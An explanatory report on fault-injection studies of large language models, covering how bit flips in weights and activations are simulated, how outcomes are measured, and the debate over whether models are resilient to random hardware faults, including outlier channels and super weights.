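# How large language models respond to small random weight changes: findings from fault-injection studies

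## How a fault-injection study is done

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It consists mostly of stored numbers, several billion in a typical model, and the hardware that stores and multiplies them occasionally corrupts one. Radiation, electromagnetic interference or a dip in voltage can turn a stored 0 into a 1 without harming the chip. Engineers call this a soft error or a transient fault. These errors are too rare to wait for, so researchers use fault injection, which means they change a value on purpose in a running model and record what happens to the output.

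Fault-injection studies of language models have reached conflicting conclusions. Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) found the models "quite resilient to transient faults overall". Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, revisited that conclusion and called the models "not truly resilient to random bit-flips". Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers design their experiments: which number to corrupt, for how long, how many at once, and what to count as damage.

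### What the model computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of transformer blocks that have the same design but different weights.

Most of the arithmetic inside a block is matrix multiplication. A linear layer takes an input vector x and computes y = Wx, so each output value is yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. The entries of W are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The values in x and y are activations, intermediate results that the model recomputes for every token. A fault that adds an error δ to the weight Wᵢⱼ shifts yᵢ by δxⱼ for every token that passes through the layer, while a fault that adds δ to yᵢ itself initially affects only one token.

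Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between a token's query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value goes into a blend, which an output projection then processes. The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result with a matrix called the down projection. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested Gemma 7B, a Google model whose down projection reduces 24,576 numbers to 3,072.

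Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to a running total h:

h ← h + attention(norm(h)), then h ← h + feedforward(norm(h)).

This running total is the residual stream, and an error that enters it passes to later blocks unless something downstream cancels it. The function norm normalises the vector before each part, commonly by dividing every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplying by a learned factor. Normalisation limits the size of a large error before it reaches the next matrix. It can also distort the other entries, because one very large entry increases the divisor and shrinks the rest towards zero.

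After the last block, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. Most of these experiments use greedy decoding, which outputs the token with the highest score. Generation begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values of every prompt token in memory. This key-value cache spares the model from processing the prompt again at each step. Prefill also produces the first output token. In the decode phase, the model repeatedly takes its latest token as input, reads the cache, produces the next token and adds to the cache. Unlike most engineers, Huang and colleagues count only the pass that fills the cache as prefill. They run the last prompt token again as a separate first-token stage so that they can inject a fault into either stage.

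### How a computer stores a weight

Most language models keep their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign s. A group of bits holds the exponent e, which sets the order of magnitude, and the remaining bits hold the mantissa m, which supplies the finer digits. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m/2ᵏ),

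where k is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. The format float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15. Its rival bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and a bias of 127, which gives it a far wider range and coarser steps.

In bfloat16, the weight 0.15625 is stored as 1.25 × 2⁻³. The sign bit is 0, the exponent field holds 124 (01111100 in binary) and the mantissa field holds 32 (0100000), because 1 + 32/128 = 1.25. Engineers number the bits from the right, so bit 0 is the least significant mantissa bit, bit 14 is the top exponent bit and bit 15 is the sign. A bit flip changes one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and its effect depends heavily on the bit's position. Flipping bit 0 here changes the weight by less than one per cent, while flipping bit 14 raises it to about 5 × 10³⁷.

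### Kinds of fault and kinds of outcome

A memory fault corrupts a stored value, usually a weight, and affects every later token and prompt until the value is rewritten. A computation fault corrupts an intermediate result in a single forward pass. The next pass computes correctly, but the error can remain in the cache or in a wrong token that the model has already produced. Weight noise changes many weights at once by small random amounts, either by addition (w + ε) or in proportion to the weight (w(1 + ε)). The value of ε is usually drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation sets the strength of the noise.

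Data-centre hardware protects memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory controller can locate and repair any single flipped bit in a group. The usual code cannot repair two flipped bits in the same group, though it normally reports the error. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC covers registers, caches and main memory, so they inject only two-bit memory faults. Huang and colleagues flip single bits in weights as their standard case, arguing that some GPUs and on-chip components lack full protection and that one bit is the smallest disturbance anyone can study.

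Each trial's outcome falls into one of a few classes. A fault is masked if the output passes the researchers' test for being unaffected. A wrong output with no error signal is a silent data corruption, or SDC. A fault that stops the program causes a crash, also called a detected unrecoverable error. The boundary between masked faults and SDCs depends on what counts as wrong. *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults*, the University of British Columbia's page on the project behind the 2023 study, gives an example in which the translation model T5 had to translate "The House rose and observed a minute's silence" into French. One faulty run only replaced "L'Assemblée" with "Le Parlement", which keeps the meaning. Another produced an unrelated remark about someone having had the chance to speak. A strict comparison of tokens counts both outputs as SDCs.

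In this report, collapse means either that a model's output has become meaningless, for instance one token repeated until the length limit, or that its perplexity is above a study's stated failure threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. For scores averaged over many trials, Sun and colleagues use normalised performance, which is the score with faults divided by the score without them. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly without faults and 78% with them has a normalised performance of 0.975.

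### How much corruption

Researchers state the dose in different units, which are easy to confuse. The most common choice is one fault per run. Sun and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a single inference lasts only milliseconds or seconds, so two independent faults are extremely unlikely in that time. Such an experiment measures per-fault sensitivity, which is the expected damage once a fault has occurred, but not how often faults occur.

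A study can instead set a bit error rate, which is the fraction of bits that flip. *ReaLM* (2025), which is about protecting inference against computation faults, varies this rate to control severity. It applies the rate to computed results and assumes that memory delivers correct data. For stored weights, multiplying the rate by the total number of bits gives the number of flipped bits. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, so one flipped bit corresponds to a rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹². A rate of 10⁻⁹ means around 112 wrong bits at once, and 10⁻⁶ means 112,000.

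Operators of real systems care about faults per hour, which the hardware industry measures in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Suppose a machine has one computation fault per thousand hours and an answer takes ten seconds. The chance of a fault during a given answer is then about 1 in 360,000. A model's exposure is the expected number of faults, which grows with the number of bits it stores and the time it runs. Expected damage is exposure multiplied by the sensitivity per fault, so two equally sensitive models can have different risks if one occupies ten times as much memory as the other.

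### One trial, step by step

A memory-fault trial like those of Sun and colleagues starts with a fault-free run. The researchers give the model a prompt, such as a school arithmetic problem from the GSM8K test set, and save its answer. They turn off random token sampling so that repeating the run without a fault would produce the same text.

A random number generator then picks a block, a linear layer within it, a row and column in that layer's matrix, and two of the 16 bits in the selected weight. Suppose it picks block 10, the matrix that widens the vector in the feed-forward part, row 20, column 20, and bits 14 and 3. The program flips those two bits in the copy of the model in GPU memory and leaves the billions of other weights unchanged. The model then processes the same prompt from start to finish with the altered weight in place.

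The researchers compare the new answer with their reference and record the result and the fault's location. Finally, the program flips the same two bits again, which restores the original weight exactly. Without this step, the thousandth trial would test a model with a thousand bad weights.

To simulate a computation fault, the program flips a bit in one of the output values of a chosen layer before the next layer receives it. It does this with a hook, a small function that the software library PyTorch calls when the chosen layer finishes running. In text generation, the program also randomly chooses the token at which the fault occurs. The weights are unchanged, so they don't need to be restored afterwards.

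Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to longer tasks in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* They kept a two-bit weight fault in place while a model worked as an agent, calling tools and acting on the results. A single fault-free run is a poor baseline for such tasks because agents can behave differently from one run to the next. The researchers ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without a fault and 15 to 25 times with one, for a total of 6,814 runs. They still called for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of the faults from ordinary variation.

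### Why studies sample, and how far a sample reaches

There are too many possible faults to test them all. For each prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model above has 112 billion possible single-bit faults and 840 billion ways to flip two bits within one weight. Sun and colleagues, like the other studies, therefore sample locations at random and estimate rates from the sample.

If k of n trials end badly, the estimated rate is p = k/n, and the textbook 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Ten ruined outputs in 1,000 trials give a rate of 1% ± 0.62 percentage points, or 0.38% to 1.62%. This formula is rough for rare events. Wilson's interval, a standard correction, gives 0.54% to 1.83% for the same data, and its upper end is still more than three times its lower end.

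If none of 1,000 trials ruins the output, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong because a low rate of ruined outputs could produce the same result. If each trial has probability p of ruining the output, the chance of seeing no ruined outputs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the trials rule out only rates above roughly that level. A type of fault that ruins one output in 10,000 would go unseen in about 90% of campaigns of this size. Measuring such a rate to within a tenth of its value takes around 3.8 million trials, compared with 38,000 for a rate of 1%.

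A large number of injections can make a study's results seem more general than they are. Sun and colleagues performed more than 13 million, but spread them across many combinations of model, task and fault type. On multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, they made 1,000 runs per input on standard benchmark subsets of 100 inputs, or 100,000 runs per subset. That is plenty for finding fragile locations, but 100 questions give much weaker evidence of how the results carry over to other prompts. This matters because Agarwal and colleagues found that behaviour under faults varies significantly with the input.

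Choosing a matrix first and then an element within it does not give every stored bit the same chance of selection unless larger matrices are chosen proportionally more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the 2025 study, the down projection holds 14 times as many weights as the matrix that produces the keys. If both matrices were equally likely to be chosen, any particular weight in the smaller one would be selected 14 times as often as one in the larger. Real particles strike physical area, so they are more likely to hit a larger matrix, and an average over bits accounts for this while an average over matrices does not.

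### The four main studies

Agarwal and colleagues injected faults at the level of compiled code. Other software first translates the model into LLVM IR, an intermediate language between source code and machine instructions. Their tool, LLTFI, then corrupts instructions and registers as the program runs. According to a reader's summary posted under the paper's title, *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults* (2026), the researchers flipped single bits in floating-point processor instructions and left out memory, on the grounds that error-correcting code (ECC) protects it. According to the same summary, they deliberately used only faults that leave the program's control flow intact, so the study was not designed to measure crashes.

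Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at the level of GPU instructions. They recorded which operations the GPU executes during inference, sampled from that record, and flipped a bit in a register that the selected instruction was about to use. Such a register may hold an activation, but it may also hold a memory address or a loop counter, so this method can cause crashes that bit flips in weights and layer outputs cannot. They injected one to eight faults per run. If the 4,000 runs per model on abnormal behaviour were divided evenly among these fault counts, each count got 500 runs, and a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

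Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both inject faults through PyTorch hooks or by changing weights directly, which is fast and makes it easy to identify exactly where each fault occurred. Huang's tool, LLMFI, also controls timing, so it can inject the same fault during prefill, at the first token or at a chosen decode step. Both studies simulate memory faults, but Sun and colleagues flip two random bits out of 16, while Huang and colleagues flip one. The two-bit faults include the top exponent bit in one trial out of eight, compared with one out of sixteen for single-bit faults, so they are a harsher test, other things being equal.

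| Study | Models | Faults | Level of injection | Runs | Criterion of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Five older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5 types | Single-bit processor faults | Compiler's intermediate code (LLVM IR) | Over 210,000, by the 2026 summary | Incorrect output; similarity of meaning as a second measure |
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly 7B to 8B models; Qwen2.5 from 1.5B to 32B for the effect of size | One- and two-bit computation faults; two-bit memory faults | Layer outputs and weights | Over 13 million | Wrong final answer against the answer key; quality scores for translation, summaries and question answering |
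| Chai and colleagues | Six, from 124M to 3.2B | One to eight bit flips per run | GPU instructions | 3,000 to 5,000 per model in most experiments; 500 per instruction type or bit position | Any token that differs from the fault-free output; crashes as a separate class |
| Huang and colleagues | Three main models, from 3.8B to 8.5B, on 13 tasks | Single-bit computation and memory faults | Layer outputs and weights, at a chosen stage | 10 per input in each setting | Fall in task accuracy against clean runs |

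The studies measure the effect of a fault differently, as the last column shows. Chai and colleagues compare each output with what the same model produces without a fault, so a harmless synonym counts as corruption. Sun and colleagues compare final answers with the correct answer, so a fault that changes every step of a calculation but not the result counts as masked. They also count an answer as corrupted when the model would have got the question wrong anyway, and dividing by the clean score corrects for this only on average. Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, so a fault that spoils one answer and a fault that corrects another cancel out.

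## The case that language models tolerate random faults

Engineers expected neural networks to tolerate faults long before large language models existed. One wrong bit in an address or a counter can crash a conventional program, but a neural network spreads its work over thousands or millions of weights, few of which matter much individually. If that holds for language models too, a random fault is usually harmless and average losses should be small. According to Sun and colleagues, operators commonly ignore random faults because earlier studies found neural networks resilient to them.

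### Early networks and image classifiers

The expectation of graceful degradation came from experiments that removed parts of a network. Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993) showed that the accuracy of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of fully connected layers, declines gradually as nodes or weights are removed. Other researchers deleted weights on purpose to make networks smaller. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) cite this work in *Ares* but point out that hardware faults do not usually remove a weight. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, so the error is never larger than the weight itself, whereas a flipped bit can make the weight many times larger.

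Memory uses less energy at a lower voltage but makes more errors. Hardware designers therefore wanted to know how many errors a network could tolerate, since one that works with some wrong bits can run on less energy. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to withstand random bit errors in their stored weights.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) studied computation faults in four image classifiers by simulating an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. They injected 3,000 random faults, one per run, into each type of latch, a small circuit that holds a value between steps. Their main criterion for failure was a change in the top-ranked label. In AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 classes, 0.38% of faults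 changed the label with 32-bit floating-point numbers. With 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point, the rate was 7.19% when the format covered a much wider range of values than the network needed, and 240 times lower when it covered a narrower range.

In AlexNet, an average of 84.36% of faults never reached the last layer because ReLU or max pooling erased them. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and discards the rest. This explanation carries over poorly to language models, which have no pooling layers. The models that Huang and colleagues tested also mostly use SiLU instead of ReLU, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets small negative values through.

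Li and colleagues also found that the size of an error mattered more than the number of values it spread to. In AlexNet, 80% of the faulty values that changed the label were outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. Although a single fault was unlikely to cause a failure, the researchers calculated that one unprotected accelerator, Eyeriss, could exceed the failure limit for self-driving cars by orders of magnitude.

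Reagen and colleagues corrupted many stored weights at once in six image and speech recognition networks, using a range of bit error rates. Their simulation matched a real chip to within 12% on average. With 16-bit fixed-point weights, the highest error rate that did not reduce accuracy ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the large image classifier VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small digit recogniser of the LeNet family. These rates differ by a factor of 1,500, but the networks also differ in size. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, so its limit corresponds to roughly nine wrong bits, while the LeNet network has about 600,000 weights and a limit of roughly 58 wrong bits.

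Beyond these limits, accuracy declined slowly at first and then fell steeply. The averages were also skewed. Across 100 random fault patterns in LeNet at a bit error rate of 10⁻³, a few bad patterns raised the mean classification error to 12.2%, while the median was 6.8%.

### Average losses in language models

Agarwal and colleagues extended this research to language models in 2023. Their detailed results are reported here second-hand from the 2026 summary, *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, which reports an average silent data corruption rate of 0.9%, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. Even at the highest rate, about 98 faults in 100 left the output unchanged. The tasks included medical question answering, code completion, translation, sentiment analysis and text generation.

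The researchers had good reason to call these models quite resilient. Their count of corrupted outputs included paraphrases that kept the meaning, so the rate of harmful changes was lower than 0.9%. The count also included errors that a user might not notice, such as the wrong protein name in a medical answer or Java code that compiled with the wrong logic.

Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues may overstate the damage from computation faults because they inject them into layer outputs. UBC reports that TensorFI, a tool that corrupts the outputs of whole operations, underestimated reliability by a factor of 3.5 on average compared with the group's instruction-level tool. Agarwal (2023), in *Resilience assessment of machine learning applications under hardware faults*, explains that TensorFI treats every fault as if it corrupts a layer's output, when some faults vanish earlier. The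 factor of 3.5 comes from six popular machine-learning programs, however, and could be different for a large language model.

The 0.9% figure comes from more than 210,000 injections, so its sampling error is tiny if the trials are independent. The choice of models and prompts is a bigger concern. Sun and colleagues object that the 2023 study used only 10 inputs per dataset and models of 38.9 million to 222.9 million parameters, far smaller than the models people now use.

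In fault-injection experiments on larger models, scores fell by an average of only 2.28% relative to the fault-free score across all tasks, models and fault types. The average loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative tasks, where the model writes out its answer. The largest average loss on any dataset was 3.85%, on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, the average change was 0.04%.

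Huang and colleagues report that average scores across three models fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on generative ones. These largest drops were on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a programming test, under the most damaging combination of fault type and timing. Memory faults that began later in generation reduced the average HumanEval score by only 0.58 points.

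Similar drops in percentage points can be very different relative losses if the fault-free scores differ. The three models averaged 83.71% on BoolQ without faults, so a drop of 4.25 points is a relative loss of about 5%. They averaged 42.43% on HumanEval, so a drop of 5.01 points is a relative loss of nearly 12%. Sun and colleagues measure relative loss, and by that measure the HumanEval result looks much less reassuring than it does in points.

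Some of the small losses are also poor evidence of tolerance, because a model that already scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. Huang and colleagues give this warning about their multilingual tasks. On one of them, the average score was 43.63% without faults and never fell by more than 0.56 points. On TruthfulQA, computation faults sometimes raised the score, which offset losses elsewhere in the overall average. Even so, the results are consistent across more than a dozen tasks, with faults lowering the score by a few per cent on average, and often by less.

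### Why most faults have no effect

Most faults in a weight don't change the text, because they barely alter the weight, have a negligible effect once added to thousands of other terms, or shift the final scores too little to change the chosen token.

The weight 0.15625 in bfloat16 has 16 possible single-bit flips, and 15 of them leave it between −0.16 and 0.63. Flips in the mantissa change it slightly, the sign flip gives −0.15625, and seven of the eight exponent flips either shrink it or multiply it by two or four. Only a flip of the top exponent bit produces an enormous number. The same is true of every weight between −2 and 2, because its top exponent bit is 0 and the format cannot represent a magnitude of 2 or more while that bit stays 0. Language model weights are usually well below 2 in magnitude, so a random single-bit flip in a 16-bit weight has about a 15 in 16 chance of leaving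 a number of moderate size.

A moderate error in one weight changes only one term of a large sum. An output value yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ might add up 4,096 products. If the products are similar in size and have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically √4096 = 64 times as large as one product. An error as large as the original weight therefore shifts the total by about 1/64 of its usual size, or 1.6%. If the next layer also adds up 4,096 similar products, only one of them includes the affected value, so each output shifts by about 0.02% of its usual size. Real activations are less uniform than this, and a weight that multiplies an unusually large input has more influence, but the calculation shows why a typical error has less effect with each layer.

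*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) provides some experimental support for this redundancy. It compared two digit recognisers on a simulated accelerator. Faults changed the result about a tenth as often in LeNet as in a small fully connected network, which the study attributes to LeNet's redundancy. However, the networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate redundancy as the cause.

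The last step is the choice of token. Under greedy decoding, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the highest score is s₁ and the runner-up's is s₂, and a fault changes them by e₁ and e₂. The runner-up overtakes only if

e₂ − e₁ > s₁ − s₂.

If a fault changes no score by more than ε, the chosen token stays the same whenever the highest score, s₁, exceeds the second highest, s₂, by more than 2ε.

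Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Water freezes at zero degrees" and gives "Celsius" a score of 12.0 and "centigrade" a score of 10.5. A fault lowers the first score to 11.7 and raises the second to 10.9. The model still writes "Celsius", although the word's probability would have fallen from 82% to 69% if these were the only two candidates. If the original gap had been 0.5 instead of 1.5, the same changes in score would have made the model write "centigrade".

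This reasoning predicts that uncertain models are more fragile, since they tend to have narrower gaps. The 2025 accelerator study fits this prediction. LeNet's training accuracy was 98.6% on handwritten digits but 70.8% on photographs of objects, and harmful faults were more than ten times as common with the photographs. However, the study did not report the gaps, and the task changed along with the accuracy.

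The score gap also helps to explain why generative tasks suffer more than multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice answer depends on one comparison, and Sun and colleagues observe that small shifts in the options' scores often leave the correct option on top. A written answer depends on a comparison at every token. If a faulty weight had a 0.1% chance of changing each token independently, it would change at least one token in 18% of 200-token answers. But Sun and colleagues found that a model can sometimes recover from a wrong token before it reaches its conclusion. When they injected computation faults while two models were writing out their reasoning on GSM8K, the accuracy of the final answers barely changed.

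### Limits of the argument

The argument for masking depends on the initial error being small. A flip of the top exponent bit, which turns 0.15625 into about 5 × 10³⁷, breaks that assumption. Even if the weight multiplies an input of only 0.01, the product is 5 × 10³⁵, and the other 4,095 products in the sum are far too small to offset it. Dividing the error by 64 at each of two layers still leaves more than 10³². Even after normalisation, the argument does not guarantee that the scores will move by less than half the gap. The top exponent bit is flipped in one trial in sixteen, which is often enough to matter even though the typical fault is still harmless. Experiments are needed to show how often such a flip ruins the output, and some do find rare collapses.

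The average losses also don't show whether a model tolerates random faults. A mean loss of 2.28% could result from every fault slightly reducing output quality, or from one fault in 44 reducing the score to zero and the other 43 having no effect. The model tolerates every fault in the sample only in the first case.

An operator who only wants to minimise the total number of wrong answers could reasonably reply that only the mean matters. At the earlier rate of one computation fault per 360,000 answers, and the 0.9% corruption rate from the 2023 study, about one answer in 40 million would change. That is a strong reason not to worry about isolated computation faults, but a weaker one for faults in stored weights. A corrupted weight stays in place, so a ruinous fault can cause bad answers for every user until someone reloads the model.

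## The case that random faults can ruin a language model

Sun and colleagues argue that language models are not resilient to faults, because the text their models generated after a fault was often much worse than a reader would expect from the average scores.

### The largest losses

The study's worst result came from two-bit memory faults on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.09% of its fault-free accuracy, and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3-7B lost 9.36%.

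Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into two types. Subtly wrong answers read normally but contain a mistake, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Distorted answers consist of repeated or meaningless tokens. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, while computation faults distorted 0.89% to 1.21%. These figures appear to be for Qwen, since Falcon's rate under computation faults was below 0.1%.

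The distorted outputs could account for nearly all of Qwen's loss in accuracy. If 13.28% of faults destroyed the answer regardless of the question, and the other faults had no net effect, accuracy would fall by 13.28% in relative terms, close to the measured loss of 13.09%. This fits occasional collapse much better than a slight decline after every fault, though it isn't proof, because gains and losses among the fluent answers could also have cancelled out. The 13.28% rate is also close to 12.5%, the share of two-bit faults that include the top exponent bit.

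Falcon received the same kind of fault and produced fewer distorted answers, so even a severe change to a weight does not always ruin the output. Sun and colleagues suggest that Falcon's weights are spread over a wider range, which could make a flipped value less extreme by comparison, but they say they cannot identify the cause precisely.

### Random flips in 8-bit models

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) proposed a defence against bit flips and also measured what random flips do to unprotected models. Liu and Chen first tested OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers, a format in which no flip can make a weight extremely large. Each bit in the linear layers had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. They ran the test 500 times, using a different random seed each time to change the pattern of flips. In most trials the perplexity stayed close to normal,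 but in 26 (5.2%) it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

OPT-125M has 12 blocks with about 7.1 million linear-layer weights each, for a total of 85 million weights, or 680 million bits. At a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, each trial therefore flipped around 204,000 bits, or roughly one bit in every 400 weights. The model survived most trials, which is good evidence that the typical flip is harmless.

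Liu and Chen found single faulty bits that reproduced a collapse without the accumulated damage of all 204,000 errors. They identified these bits by narrowing down the faults in representative collapsed trials and replaying isolated ones in an otherwise intact model.

Their result also gives a rough estimate of the number of such bits. Suppose F bits can each ruin the model alone, and let r be the bit error rate. A trial misses all of them with probability (1 − r)^F, which is about e^(−rF). Since 94.8% of trials did not collapse, F = −ln(0.948)/0.0003, or about 180. With sampling error alone, F could be from 120 to 260. The estimate is probably too high, because it attributes all 26 collapses to single bits, and Liu and Chen traced only some of them to single bits.

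By this estimate, about one in every 3.8 million bits in OPT-125M can ruin the model if flipped alone, so 1,000 trials that each flip one random bit would almost certainly hit none of them.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,000 trials on each of four other models at the same bit error rate. The table gives their results for the unprotected versions, along with the calculated number of flips for OPT-125M.

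| Model | Flipped bits per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 204,000 | 5.2% | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B received almost the same number of flips, yet Llama collapsed in one trial and Qwen in 34. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. If one model passes the test, an operator cannot safely assume that another model of the same size is also robust.

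### Why a few weights matter so much

In real models, a few entries in the activation vector are far larger than the rest. These entries, called outliers, each occupy a fixed position, or channel, in the vector. They make the products in a layer's sum differ in size, but the argument that errors fade as they spread depends on those products being similar.

The single-bit failures that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M all involved weights that multiply the same outlier channel. That channel's activation reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error of 0.5 in one of these weights can therefore shift the output by about 3, while the same error in a weight that multiplies an ordinary channel usually shifts it by no more than 0.1.

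An error in the outlier's weight also has a disproportionate effect on the total. Each output of the layer is the sum of 768 products. If the weights are all about the same size w and the ordinary inputs are as large as 0.2, the 767 ordinary products typically add up to √767 × 0.2w, or 5.5w, while the outlier's product is 6w. An error as large as the weight therefore changes the output by about as much as all the ordinary products combined. The same error in a sum of 4,096 similar products changes that sum by only 1.6%. Each output has its own weight for the outlier channel, so an error in any of thousands of weights could have this effect.

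Two years earlier, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported a more extreme case in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. When they set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%, and the model wrote gibberish. When they kept this weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights instead, perplexity rose only to 6.08. They named such parameters super weights and found between one and six in each model they listed, always in the down projection and usually in an early block.

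A super weight multiplies an input that is already large and produces an enormous activation. The residual stream carries this activation through all the later blocks at the same position and with the same magnitude, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B reduced the activation by 75% and shifted probability towards common words and punctuation. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but after the removal the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

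Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight and manually restored the large activation. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must affect the output in other ways too.

Some bit flips have nearly the same effect as setting a weight to zero. If a bfloat16 weight has a magnitude between about 0.008 and 2, four of its 16 possible flips divide it by 256 or more. Other flips might do no harm. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3 and found that some increases slightly improved accuracy.

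Super weights are also too few to explain the distorted answers from Qwen2.5-7B. If a model has 7 billion weights and one of them is a super weight, a random fault has about a one in 7 billion chance of hitting it. Nearly all the faults that distorted 13.28% of Qwen's outputs must therefore have hit other weights, and they probably did their damage by making those weights enormous. So a random fault can ruin a model either by disabling a weight the model depends on or by making an unimportant weight so large that it overwhelms the others.

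Later work supports the finding on super weights but leaves open how common they are. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models with published super weights. Perplexity rose sharply in all five, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in every sample, so the spikes are unlikely to depend on a particular prompt.

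Subramanian and colleagues removed the suspected super weights from five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. The evidence for this is weak because they may have removed the wrong weights. They chose the weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for activation spikes and found that a super weight need not be the largest weight.

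Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, so they might depend less on any one weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the company Ceramic AI's blog, Wesel (2025) reports zeroing candidate super weights in several of these models. Only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text. Wesel suspects the cause is how Qwen3 balances work between its experts, but has not tested this.

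### Random and chosen flips

Researchers knew before large language models existed that flipping one bit could cripple a neural network. Hong, Frigo and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019). Its subtitle refers to "graceless degradation", in contrast to the gradual decline that engineers had expected. They were studying hardware attacks, in which the most damaging bit matters more than a typical one.

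Flipping chosen bits can show that a model has fragile points, but estimating how rarely random faults hit them requires random trials. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped the signs of up to 100,000 random weights in 48 image classifiers, and in many of them accuracy did not consistently fall. Yet flipping two chosen signs cut the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%. Even chosen flips are often harmless. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five methods to select 64 bits each in three language models and flipped the bits one at a time. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of the 64 bits from one method raised perplexity above 1,000, while all 64 from another left it below 100. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the bits selected by four of the five methods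 raised perplexity to 100.

### Why rare collapses matter to an operator

A rare collapse may not matter much to an individual user. If faults ruined one answer in 10 million, someone who asks 20 questions a day would wait, on average, almost 1,400 years for a ruined answer, and could usually just ask again. The ordinary mistakes a model makes without any faults would be a far bigger problem.

At the same failure rate, an operator that serves 100 million answers a day would expect ten of them to be ruined. If computation faults caused them, they would be scattered among users, and asking again would fix most of them. Asking again does not help after a memory fault, because that copy of the model is still using the corrupted weight.

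On a server that reloads its weights once a day, a memory fault that strikes at a random time lasts 12 hours on average. At five answers per second, the server gives 216,000 answers in that time. If 13% of faults distort the output, as in Qwen's GSM8K results, roughly one fault in eight would spoil nearly every answer until the reload, while the rest would distort almost nothing. The average of about 28,000 spoiled answers per fault therefore doesn't describe a typical fault.

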